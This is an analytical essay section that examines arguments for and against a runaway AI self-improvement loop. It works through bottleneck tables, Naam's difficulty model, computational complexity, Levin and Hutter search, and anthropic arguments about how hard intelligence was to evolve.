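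AI systems can still produce a lot of data themselves. At ten words a second, 116,000 copies would write about 100 billion words a day. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. The copies would write that much in less than four months.

A model can produce plenty of text to train on, but training on its own unchecked writing mostly reinforces what it has already learned. The writing becomes valuable when something outside the model can sort the good from the bad. This is easy in some fields, such as programming, where code can be run, and arithmetic, where answers can be checked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero on such problems, rewarding correct answers without giving it any worked solutions by people. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition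 for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This is good evidence that a company can run low on human text and still have ways to train its models. It isn't evidence that human text is dispensable, because R1-Zero started from a model trained on a great deal of it.

AI research is fairly well suited to this, because most ideas in it can be tried out on a computer. Davidson and colleagues write that AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate their own software research. That seems too strong. The results that matter most come from large experiments, which are slow and expensive, so a company can't collect millions of them. (Whether learning from human examples holds a system near the human level is a separate question, for a later section.)

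### Known tricks

The first capable system will be built with the techniques that its developers know, can combine and have had time to test at full scale. It probably won't include rival companies' secret techniques, or ideas that looked promising in small experiments but were never tested at full scale.

It also won't contain tricks that nobody has found, and new tricks have been the main source of progress for years. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model further after training. One such trick often helps as much in some domain as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. We can't simply multiply these numbers, because two tricks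 may fix the same weakness. But since researchers kept finding gains this large, they probably weren't close to running out of tricks. Ord also lists faster ways to multiply matrices that AI found, which shows that AI can find something new even in a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades.

Some sources of improvement do run out. Eth and Davidson also report a survey of algorithms of all kinds over several decades. On very large problems, close to half of the algorithm families had seen essentially no gain in efficiency, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Sorting is a familiar example of improvement running out. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs provably needs about n log n comparisons, and methods that achieve this have existed since the 1940s. Later methods have improved on them only by constant factors.

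Nobody has a comparable proof for training a neural network. Launch will probably use up most of the *known* tricks, as the argument requires, but its conclusion needs the unknown ones to be used up as well. (How much further efficiency could go is also a matter for later.)

### Is the loop already running?

Other sceptics think that self-improvement started long ago and that we can already see its results. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for a machine, have helped people write better compilers since the 1950s. Chip designers rely on software that needs a lot of computing power, and better chips run that software faster. Since neither process has caused an explosion, these sceptics doubt that machines will cause one just by helping to build better machines.

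Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, raised this question in a January 2018 series on the Princeton CITP blog. He wrote that believers in the Singularity (roughly, an intelligence explosion that changes human life forever) have to explain why it "hasn't happened already", and promised to return to the question. The fourth post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, is about error rates instead, but he had already given the obvious evidence. Computing power grew by 60% a year for several decades, a ten-billion-fold improvement, and life changed only gradually. Computers helped design computers for most of that time, and the result was steady exponential growth.

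The usual reply is that people were still doing part of the work. Loosemore dates the explosion from the day a sufficiently qualified AI starts work at an AI laboratory. Until then, he argues, human thought is the slowest step, so growth continues as usual.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks makes this precise. Suppose that people do a fixed share of the work at their ordinary speed, and AI does the rest faster. The table gives the speed of the whole process, compared with people doing everything:

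| Share left to people | AI 10 times as fast | 20 times | 100 times | 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 16.8 | 50 | 67 |
| none | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |

In the first row, doubling the AI's speed from 100 to 200 makes research only 4% faster. With 1% of the work left to people, the same doubling makes research 33% faster, and with nothing left to people, it makes research twice as fast. A better AI therefore hardly speeds up the making of the next one until people do almost none of the work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Even if the assistant did its part instantly, the new AI would be finished only about 1% faster. We shouldn't expect to see an explosion at that stage, even if one is coming.

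The history of chips may even count against the sceptic. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of total hardware research effort has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a 32-fold increase. If computers had done the research, doubling the effort would have made computing 32 times cheaper, which could have paid for far more effort in the next round. On this view, growth stayed steady because people couldn't turn the extra computing power into extra researchers. Davidson and colleagues add that the gain would be smaller if only the thinking increased, without more laboratories and equipment, and that it will shrink as chips approach physical limits. They still put the chance that a loop of AI improving chip technology would accelerate by itself at about 65%.

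So past growth is weak evidence about a loop without people. But the reply doesn't prove that such a loop would take off, because something else may be almost as slow as people were. The candidates Eth and Davidson name are limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They think more efficient algorithms could gradually ease both limits. If that turns out to be hard, training runs will become the new bottleneck once the last human step is gone.

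The change is also unlikely to be sudden. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers can move to the ones that remain, so the human share will probably shrink gradually. Most of the change in the table comes near the end, so undramatic early stages are weak evidence that later ones will be undramatic too.

### Nothing left to find, in theory

The argument also has a purely theoretical version. Computer scientists know of methods that are, in a certain sense, as fast as any method can be. A system that started with one of these could not make itself any faster, in that sense, by rewriting itself.

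The oldest is universal search, which Leonid Levin described in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). It works on problems where a right answer is easy to recognise, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin's method runs every possible program at once and checks whatever they produce. A program that is L bits long gets a share of 2^(−L) of the computing time, so short programs get the most. (In the code he uses, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.) If some program of L bits can find and check the answer in t steps, then universal search will succeed within about

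2^L × t steps

even though nobody knew which program to look for. The factor 2^L depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Computer scientists often ignore such constants and compare only how running times grow as problems get larger. By this *asymptotic* standard, universal search is as fast as the best program there is.

Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes an algorithm that, unlike Levin's method, doesn't need answers that are easy to check. It starts from any program that solves the problem correctly, however slowly. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that another program always gives the same answers within a certain time limit. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus a fixed amount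 of time for the search and some time for calculating the limits. On large problems the search time stops mattering, and the time spent calculating limits usually does too.

If an AI starts with one of these methods, it can never rewrite itself into a program in the method's range whose advantage keeps growing as problems get larger. It can only improve constant factors and fixed overheads, so there seems to be little left for self-improvement to achieve.

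But the constants can be enormous. A program of 1,000 bits is only about as long as two lines of English text, yet 2^L is then 2^1000, or roughly 10^301. If the cluster from the copying example had been running since the Big Bang, it would have done about 5 × 10^37 steps by now. Even if the program solved the problem in a single step, universal search might need 10^263 times as many steps as that cluster would have done.

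The fixed overhead of Hutter's algorithm is no better in practice. If the program we start with takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and a faster one takes n², Hutter's algorithm will eventually run faster than the program we started with. But if the search takes 2^1000 steps, this happens only when n is around 10^100, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

All practical progress in computing happens within these constants, so none of it is an improvement by the asymptotic standard. Shortening a program by one bit halves the bound on the time universal search takes to find it. If a system learned enough about which programs are useful that it could describe the same 1,000-bit program in 900 bits, the search would be about 10^30 times faster. If it could describe the program in 40 bits, the search would take about a trillion steps instead of 10^301, and an ordinary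 computer can run a trillion steps in minutes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed his *Gödel Machines* (2003) with this weakness in mind. A Gödel machine is a program that contains a formal description of itself, its hardware and its goal, and searches for proofs about them. When it proves that rewriting its code would serve the goal better than continuing to search, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, so it can try to reduce the constants that Levin's and Hutter's methods leave unchanged.

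The difficulty is finding the first proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites may have no proof within the machine's own formal system, and a proof that does exist may be too long to find. Such a machine could stay at its starting level for billions of years even if it had enormous room for improvement.

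## Does exponentially growing difficulty stop self-improvement?

Suppose that plenty of improvements are left to find at launch. A self-improvement loop could still stall if each one is much harder to find than the last. The argument goes like this:

1. The more intelligent a machine is, the harder it is to design.
2. Difficulty rises faster than intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent might be four times as hard to design, or eight times, or much worse.
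3. So although each machine is a better designer than its maker, its extra ability doesn't keep up with the extra difficulty, and improvement fades out.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that research gets harder as it progresses. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish near the surface first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, which is at least a fortyfold rise in difficulty. But in a self-improvement loop, unlike in drug research, each discovery also makes the researchers better at finding the next one. Whether growing difficulty stops the loop depends on whether it rises faster than the researchers' ability.

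### Naam's model

The best-known version of the argument is in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), where the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam compared designing minds to simulating molecules. Chemists now get trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, but exact simulation is still infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing intelligence might grow in the same way. In that case, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself.

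The 70% figure is a slip. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, points out that the AI could get to 100% by copying itself. Naam probably divided √2, about 1.4, by 2. But the AI would be limited to building a mind at level √2 only if a team at level 1 could build nothing better than another mind at level 1, and in his example the team has already built one at level 2. Naam replaced the figure in an updated version of his own essay, where the AI builds a mind 40% more intelligent than itself, which builds another that is 19% more intelligent again, and so on, until the gains top out at an overall doubling.

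One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, graphed the model for several kinds of difficulty. He defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that a mind at level 1 can build one at level 2. That is enough to reconstruct the arithmetic. (The formulas below are a reconstruction, not Naam's own working, but they give his corrected figures.)

Let D(I) be the difficulty of designing a mind at level I. In one round of the loop, a mind at level 1 can do D(2) units of work, so a mind at level I can do I times as much. The best machine it can build has a level I′ for which

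D(I′) = I × D(2)

If difficulty is quadratic, this becomes I′ = 2√I. A mind at level 2 builds one at level 2.83, which is 41% better. That mind builds one at level 3.36, which is 19% better. Improvement stops at level 4, where I = 2√I.

| Difficulty of level I | Levels after rounds 1 to 4 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| I² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| I³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.8 |
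| e^I | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.1 |

(The exponential ceiling is higher than the cubic one because e^I rises more slowly than I³ between levels 2 and 4. It overtakes only further up.)

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to linear. If difficulty is I^p, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p − 1)), which is 8 for p = 1.5, 64 for p = 1.2 and 2,048 for p = 1.1. Level 1 is the ability of the whole team that built the first AI, which Naam thinks would take tens of thousands of people. Even with p = 2, which Naam's conclusion counts as no takeoff, a single machine at the ceiling of 4 would do four times the work of that whole team.

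### Keeping the last design

The ceilings exist because the model makes every machine design its successor from scratch in one round. A mind at level 4 therefore spends the whole round working out how to build another mind at level 4, though it could have built one by copying itself.

Engineers don't work like this. They start from the current design and look for ways to improve it. So suppose instead that I^p is the total cost of all the research needed to get to level I, that each generation keeps what earlier ones discovered, and that a mind at level I does research at a rate proportional to I. Then

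d(I^p)/dt = kI, which gives dI/dt = (k/p) I^(2 − p)

This is the standard equation for the loop, with r = 2 − p. If cost is quadratic, r is 0 and the level grows linearly with time. If cost is cubic, r is −1 and the level grows with the square root of time. If cost is exponential, the level grows roughly like the logarithm of time.

The next table uses rounds of the same length as before, so that a mind at level 1 still needs one round to get to level 2. (This arithmetic isn't Naam's either.)

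| Total cost of level I | Growth | Rounds to reach 10 | Rounds to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | exponential | 4 | 7 |
| I² | linear | 8 | about 70 |
| I³ | square root of time | 23 | about 2,100 |
| e^I | logarithmic | about 530 | about 6 × 10^40 |

None of these has a ceiling. The ceiling also disappears if machines start from scratch but can take as long as they like. With quadratic difficulty, a mind at level 4 can't design one at level 5 in a single round, but it can in 1.6 rounds. So Naam's ceilings depend on machines discarding all their work at the end of every round. Gwern makes the related point that the same diminishing returns can be graphed as a smaller gain from each unit of computing, which looks like convergence, or as more units for each doubling, which doesn't.

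The calculation supports much of the sceptic's case, since linear growth isn't an explosion and a loop that needs 10^40 rounds has effectively stopped. But it does refute the claim that *any* difficulty worse than linear holds the loop near its starting point. If p is below 1, r is above 1 and the loop runs away, even though each level is harder to reach than the last.

Naam's favourite real example, the chipmaker Intel, allows a rough test. According to an economic review that Thorstad cites, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and growing budgets made up the difference. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If chipmakers had started from scratch on every chip and difficulty were quadratic, eighteen times the effort would have produced a chip about four times as good.

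Chips improved so much because each generation built on the last and because the total research needed rose slowly. In the figures from Davidson and colleagues in the last section, each doubling of cumulative hardware research made computing 32 times cheaper. The total research needed therefore grew only as the fifth root of computing per dollar, so p was about 0.2. If chips had done the research themselves, and nothing else had slowed progress, r would have been 1.8.

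But intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing per dollar. If a machine with twice the computing power is only slightly better at research, the cost of skill could rise steeply while the cost of computing hardly rises. Most of the remaining arguments are about how computing power relates to skill.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the difficulty lies in the subject matter. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the *complexity brake*. Their prime example, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, is human thought. They argued that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one structure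 tells you much less about the next than understanding one transistor tells you about another.

Allen and Greaves meant this mainly as an argument about dates. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they were disputing the prediction of a singularity by 2045. They argued that human-level AI needs the right software, and that to get it people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by then would take a huge acceleration of science.

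In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the essayist Lincoln Cannon (2011) replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scanning in mind, but the reply fits today's AI better. Developers train language models on text without a detailed theory of how the models work, let alone how the brain works. Growing difficulty did slow progress in understanding the mind, but AI developers mostly didn't need that understanding.

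Walsh argues more broadly that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder even faster. He mentions that some people think this is happening in theoretical physics. It could happen in AI research too, and relying on training rather than understanding may only delay it.

The brake may affect AI researchers less than it affects people. A human scientist spends years learning what earlier scientists found, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. An AI system can read far more and share what it learns with every copy. Thorstad grants that this removes one cause of falling productivity. He replies that AI researchers would still be affected by fishing out, because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, whoever is looking. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how fast progress would be, and Allen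 and Greaves themselves wrote only that the brake *slows* progress.

### Linear gains from exponential computing

Computer chess provides some data for the sceptical view. In the second post of his Princeton CITP series, Felten points out that the linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings took more than thirty years of exponential growth in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He then supposes that machine design is like chess, so that a designer's performance rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If the rate of improvement is proportional to that logarithm, intelligence grows like T log T, where T is time.

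This is only a little faster than linear. A machine that starts with an intelligence of 2 and improves at a rate equal to the natural logarithm of its intelligence reaches about 7,800 after a thousand units of time and about 15.5 million after a million. So Felten's loop never levels off, but it doesn't explode either. He says that nobody can know whether machine design resembles chess in this way, though he finds it very plausible, and he puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. That is a fair demand to make of Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

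Thorstad generalises the point. On almost any measure, he argues, exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains in performance at best. If intelligence behaves the same way, then making it grow exponentially would take faster-than-exponential growth in computing. His main evidence comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who collected records of performance and computing power in five fields:

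| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

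The evidence is solid for chess (31 data points) and Go (104), but weaker for protein folding and oil. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 publications and found usable figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies, but two had too little data and a third had data they didn't trust, which left only BP.

The last column probably overstates the contribution of computing power. Programmers improved their algorithms over the same decades that computers got faster, and comparing performance with computing power can't easily separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues note that IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov, but a modern program could have played at his level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. That gain came from software, which is what a self-improving system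 would work on.

The word "linear" is also a problem because three of the five measures have a built-in limit. A forecast's error can't fall below zero, a protein model can't score more than 100, and BP can't succeed in more than 100% of its wells. At 43 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing, BP's success rate would go from 0 to 100% with about a 200-fold increase. These three measures couldn't have grown exponentially for long, however intelligent the programs became.

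The other two use Elo ratings, and a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by four, so the odds grow roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6. If we replace ratings with odds in Felten's calculation, intelligence grows like T^2.5 instead of T log T, and after a thousand units of time it is above 3 million instead of 7,800. Neither version produces runaway growth. But the same chess games support both, and we can't tell from them which is closer to the way research ability feeds back into research.

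Thorstad anticipates part of this objection. He invites anyone who dislikes his measures to name others that show consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has named a plausible one. METR has since published time horizons that grow exponentially. These are a serious answer to his challenge, although they have problems as a measure of research ability.

He also considers scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a neural network's error falls as developers add data, parameters and computing power. They show diminishing returns too. In the best-known version, from 2020, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. But this error measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and nobody knows how much an 11% reduction improves a model's ability to do research.

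Thorstad's other example is the number of transistors on a chip. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 33 million times as many. Few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who does say so has to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why more of it should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

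He is surely right that computers aren't 33 million times more intelligent in any ordinary sense. This is strong evidence against the claim that machines will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is the claim he is attacking, but weaker evidence against the self-improvement loop, which can also speed up by adding AI researchers no better than the existing ones. Sublinear returns to computing may therefore limit how far above human skill a single system gets more than they limit how fast a large population of systems makes progress.

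### Are the problems too hard?

The most theoretical version of the argument uses *computational complexity theory*, which studies how quickly the cost of solving a problem grows with its size. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps. The later ones are about whether small advantages matter in the real world, which is a question for a later section. The first three are about difficulty:

1. Most of the tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes of problems, such as the NP-hard ones.
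2. Anyone can solve these problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.

A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and each new city multiplies the number. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

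#### Hard in the worst case

The weak point in the first premise is the phrase "on every case". A problem counts as NP-hard because of its worst cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. Gwern's best example is a planning program that translates its task into a long list of yes-or-no variables and conditions on them. Finding values that meet all the conditions is another classic NP-hard problem. The program solved a case with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Trying every combination would have taken about 2 to the power of 20 million attempts.

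Some cases really are hard. Modern encryption depends on people being able to produce them on purpose. So the premise should say that most *cases* an agent meets are hard, and complexity theory doesn't show that. (Whether designing a mind is one of the hard cases is the subject of the next section.)

Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, this plausibly limits brains as much as computers. To outdo people, a machine needs better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast solution to every such problem.

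#### Good enough answers

The second premise is false for the travelling salesman problem, even when the answer must be exact. Researchers have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities. An exact answer is rarely necessary, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities, roughly every town on Earth, that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is less than half a kilometre extra per 1,000 kilometres.

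Approximation doesn't always work so well. Walsh says that there are fundamental limits to the quality of rules of thumb, and that even a superhuman intelligence won't be able to solve some classes of problems well. He gives no example, but here is one. Suppose that each condition in a list names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the right value. Choosing all the values by tossing coins meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee to meet a larger share on every list, even if we only consider lists where all the conditions can be met. This is again a result about the worst case, but it answers the objection that one can always get close to the best solution.

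Naam's better objection is that an approximate answer might be wrong, which matters for an AI that is trying to rebuild itself. A slightly long route does a delivery company little harm, but a small mistake in a new AI could make it worse than the old one. However, developers can build and test an approximate design, and keep the old AI if the new one fails. This makes self-improvement slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

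Agents can also change the problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that is worse than a person at finding its way around. Its owners can paint white lines or put barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. Similarly, an AI looking for a better design can stick to kinds of design that are easy to search and test, without having to find the best possible mind.

#### Slightly larger problems

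With a million times as much computing power, an agent can solve a problem a thousand times larger if the computation required grows with the square of the problem's size, and a hundred times larger if it grows with the cube. If the computation required doubles with every unit of size, the agent can add only 20 units. The third premise is therefore true of exponential problems but badly wrong about the others, and Naam's own analogy with chemistry involved a quadratic problem. For a quadratic problem, the trillionfold growth in computing per dollar that he mentions makes it possible to simulate a system a million times larger for the same money.

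Constant factors also matter. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, so two agents facing the same growth in difficulty can still differ greatly in performance.

Better methods sometimes do more than that. A chess program that considers ten moves at each turn has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. In the best case, a standard trick for skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice reduces the number of positions to about its square root. The program can then look about twice as far ahead on the same computer. The number of positions still grows exponentially with the number of turns, but no fixed increase in computing power would double how far the program can look at every depth.

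Finally, an agent can get more resources. In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam noted that Baumbart's graph leaves out the new hardware that arrives over time. William Hertling based his reply to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), on this point. He agrees that an AI won't shoot far past human intelligence in minutes or weeks. Suppose the first one needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each of which takes 12 hours to train and test. With no second cluster to share the work, it must try them one after another, which takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI fits on 100 computers after ten years and on one after twenty. By then, 10,000 computers could try all 1,000 ideas in 12 hours.

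Hertling's doubling time may be too optimistic. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect this trend in chips to end within the decade, and that most of the others think it has already ended. But companies can buy more chips, and better software lets them run more copies on the chips they have.

Extra copies raise the ceiling even in the from-scratch model, where every machine has to design its successor in one round. If 10,000 copies shared the work perfectly, a generous assumption, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 40,000 with quadratic difficulty, from 2.8 to about 280 with cubic difficulty, and from 3.1 to only 13.8 with exponential difficulty. Raising the exponential ceiling to 100 would take about 4 × 10^40 copies.

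## Is designing a better mind an intractable search problem?

Even if most of the problems that an intelligent agent meets are manageable in practice, a self-improvement loop depends on one problem in particular, which is finding a better mind. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is a significant probability that this problem is intractable, meaning that the computing it takes gets out of hand as the problem grows. The author posted as Squark, the name that the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy then used on the forum. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can deal with about as wide a range of problems as people can.) The argument has five steps:

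1. Designing an AI is a search. Among all possible programs, we want one that scores high on some measure of intelligence.
2. The computing needed for this search probably grows exponentially with the length of the program.
3. So evolution, with its limited resources, should have had almost no chance of finding human intelligence. It got extremely lucky, and we are here to wonder about it only because it did.
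4. Only one part of the human mind needed this luck, a hard module H. The rest, an easy module E, evolved in the ordinary way.
5. People therefore can't design a better H. They can copy the one in the brain and improve E.

If this is right, how far the ceiling lies above present humans depends on how much E can be improved. Squark finds it intuitively likely that E can be improved a lot but gives no estimate, so the ceiling could be at twice human skill or far higher. Even an unchanged H could run on faster chips or in many copies. The conclusion gives more reason for pessimism about reaching the ceiling than about its height, because someone would first have to reverse-engineer the brain, which Squark expects to take a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

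### Why the search might be exponential

The first step needs a way to score every program. Squark starts from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages a program's success over all environments a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Squark's version also accounts for limits on computing.

There are 2^n programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. The search is exponential if no method works much better than trying them all. Squark conjectures that this is the case, and supports the conjecture with resemblances to problems that computer scientists already believe are hard. A fast solution to any NP-hard problem would give a fast solution to every problem in a large class called NP. General AI would be a similar "magic wand", since people could hand any problem over to it. Squark also points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised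 method of prediction that considers every program that might have produced the data. If each program may run for at most T steps, the method takes roughly T × 2^T steps, or about 10^32 for T = 100. A machine that could solve NP-hard problems quickly could also carry out this limited version quickly.

The problem with the magic wand comparison is that people are general problem solvers, yet presumably none of them can solve NP-hard problems quickly. Squark accepts this and replies that intelligence comes in degrees, and that the resources needed rise steeply from one degree to the next. But the famous hardness results are about programs that would solve *every* problem of some kind, which self-improvement doesn't require. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes AI and other advances as already bringing most of the benefits of a fast method for NP problems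 without breaking encryption. If so, a tool can be useful for nearly everything without solving every NP problem quickly.

A commenter on Squark's post argued that the measure of intelligence is too demanding. A short, fast program can generate a good cipher's output, so the measure counts predicting that output as a simple task, although no feasible AI could do it without the key. Squark compared this to an exam with some questions that nobody can answer, which don't affect how the candidates rank. That is a good answer, but it also weakens Squark's own argument. If nobody can get full marks, the difficulty of getting them is weak evidence of how hard it is to beat the current best candidate.

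Another commenter warned against confusing how fast a cost grows with how large it is. Squark agreed that human-level AI could be affordable even if the problem is exponential. Suppose each extra point of intelligence doubles the cost of the search. Ten more points then multiply that cost by about a thousand, whether it starts at a dollar or a trillion dollars. To work out where the ceiling is, we would need to know what the first point costs and how much each point improves a mind, and the post gives neither figure.

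### Long programs can be easy to find

Squark also guesses that more intelligent programs have greater *Levin-Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of bits x, such as the code of an AI, this is the smallest value of

L(p) + log₂ T(p)

among all programs p that output x, where L(p) is the length of the program in bits and T(p) is the number of steps it takes. If the best way to produce x is a 1,000-bit program that runs for a trillion steps, the complexity of x is about 1,040. This is also the logarithm of the time that universal search might take to find x, so an AI with high complexity would be hopeless to find by blind search.

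Several commenters doubted that this is the right measure of difficulty. One pointed out that, because of the logarithm, even a search lasting 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits to the total, while stating the problem might take several kilobytes. The measure therefore mostly reflects length, and long programs aren't always hard to find. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a sequence with a complexity of nearly a million bits, without any search.

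Random bits aren't much use as an AI, but a developer needs only some program that works, so the difficulty of the search depends on how common good programs are. If one in a thousand programs of a million bits were good, finding one would take about a thousand guesses, even though nearly all the good ones would have a complexity close to a million bits.

The definition also allows a trade between program length and running time, which matters a great deal for AI. If an AI's complexity is m, a program of L bits needs at least 2^(m − L) steps to produce it, which is an enormous number if L is small. But L includes any data that comes with the program, and developers train language models on trillions of words, so they can supply information instead of computing time. High complexity therefore rules out a designer who starts from scratch, but not one with a lot of data to learn from.

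Legg proved a related theorem in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one, and a predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. He showed that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. (This is ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program without the term for time.)

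The proof starts with any predictor and builds a program that runs it and, at each step, writes the opposite of the bit it predicts. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, yet the program is hardly longer than the predictor. So every predictor fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself.

Powerful predictors must therefore be complex, but it doesn't follow that they are hard to find, because the theorem concerns only how long they must be. It also sets an extremely high standard, since a predictor could fail on the sequence designed to defeat it and still be excellent at forecasting the weather or the results of experiments.

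The theorem does limit self-improvement by a machine that runs a fixed program, takes in no data and uses no randomness. Anyone who knows the original program and how many rounds of self-improvement have passed can work out the machine's current design, so the design is never much more complex than the program and that number together. After a trillion rounds, the machine might have gained about 50 bits of complexity. By Legg's standard it would have barely improved, however much better it had become at ordinary tasks. The limit disappears once the machine can read data or run experiments.

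### Was evolution lucky?

Evolution produced human minds without foresight, which is the obvious objection to the view that designing a better mind is an intractable search problem. Chalmers and others have argued from this that people can probably produce human-level AI too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a gap in the argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who asks how hard it was would live on a planet where it happened. On the face of it, then, we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never.

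Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain why with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so if you find yourself in one of them, heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that you should favour possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely before you look at the room number. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even.

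The second assumption, if we accept it, seriously undermines Squark's third step. Someone who started out undecided should then consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces so many more observers like us. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are, and many people won't accept a rule that settles so much by reasoning alone. Squark rejected both assumptions in favour of a third approach, and in a later note called the post's treatment of the subject "unforgivably oversimplified" but kept its conclusion.

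If we make only the first assumption, we have to look at the history of life. Observer selection guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so Shulman and Bostrom look for intelligence that evolved separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The human line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to get at a bucket of food.

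Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm to a crow. A commenter on Squark's post made the same objection and added that it leaves only a narrow range for the lucky step. In slides for a talk, Shulman listed three ways to read the animal evidence. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between the cleverest animals and people, or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. Squark's argument works only if one of the last two is true.

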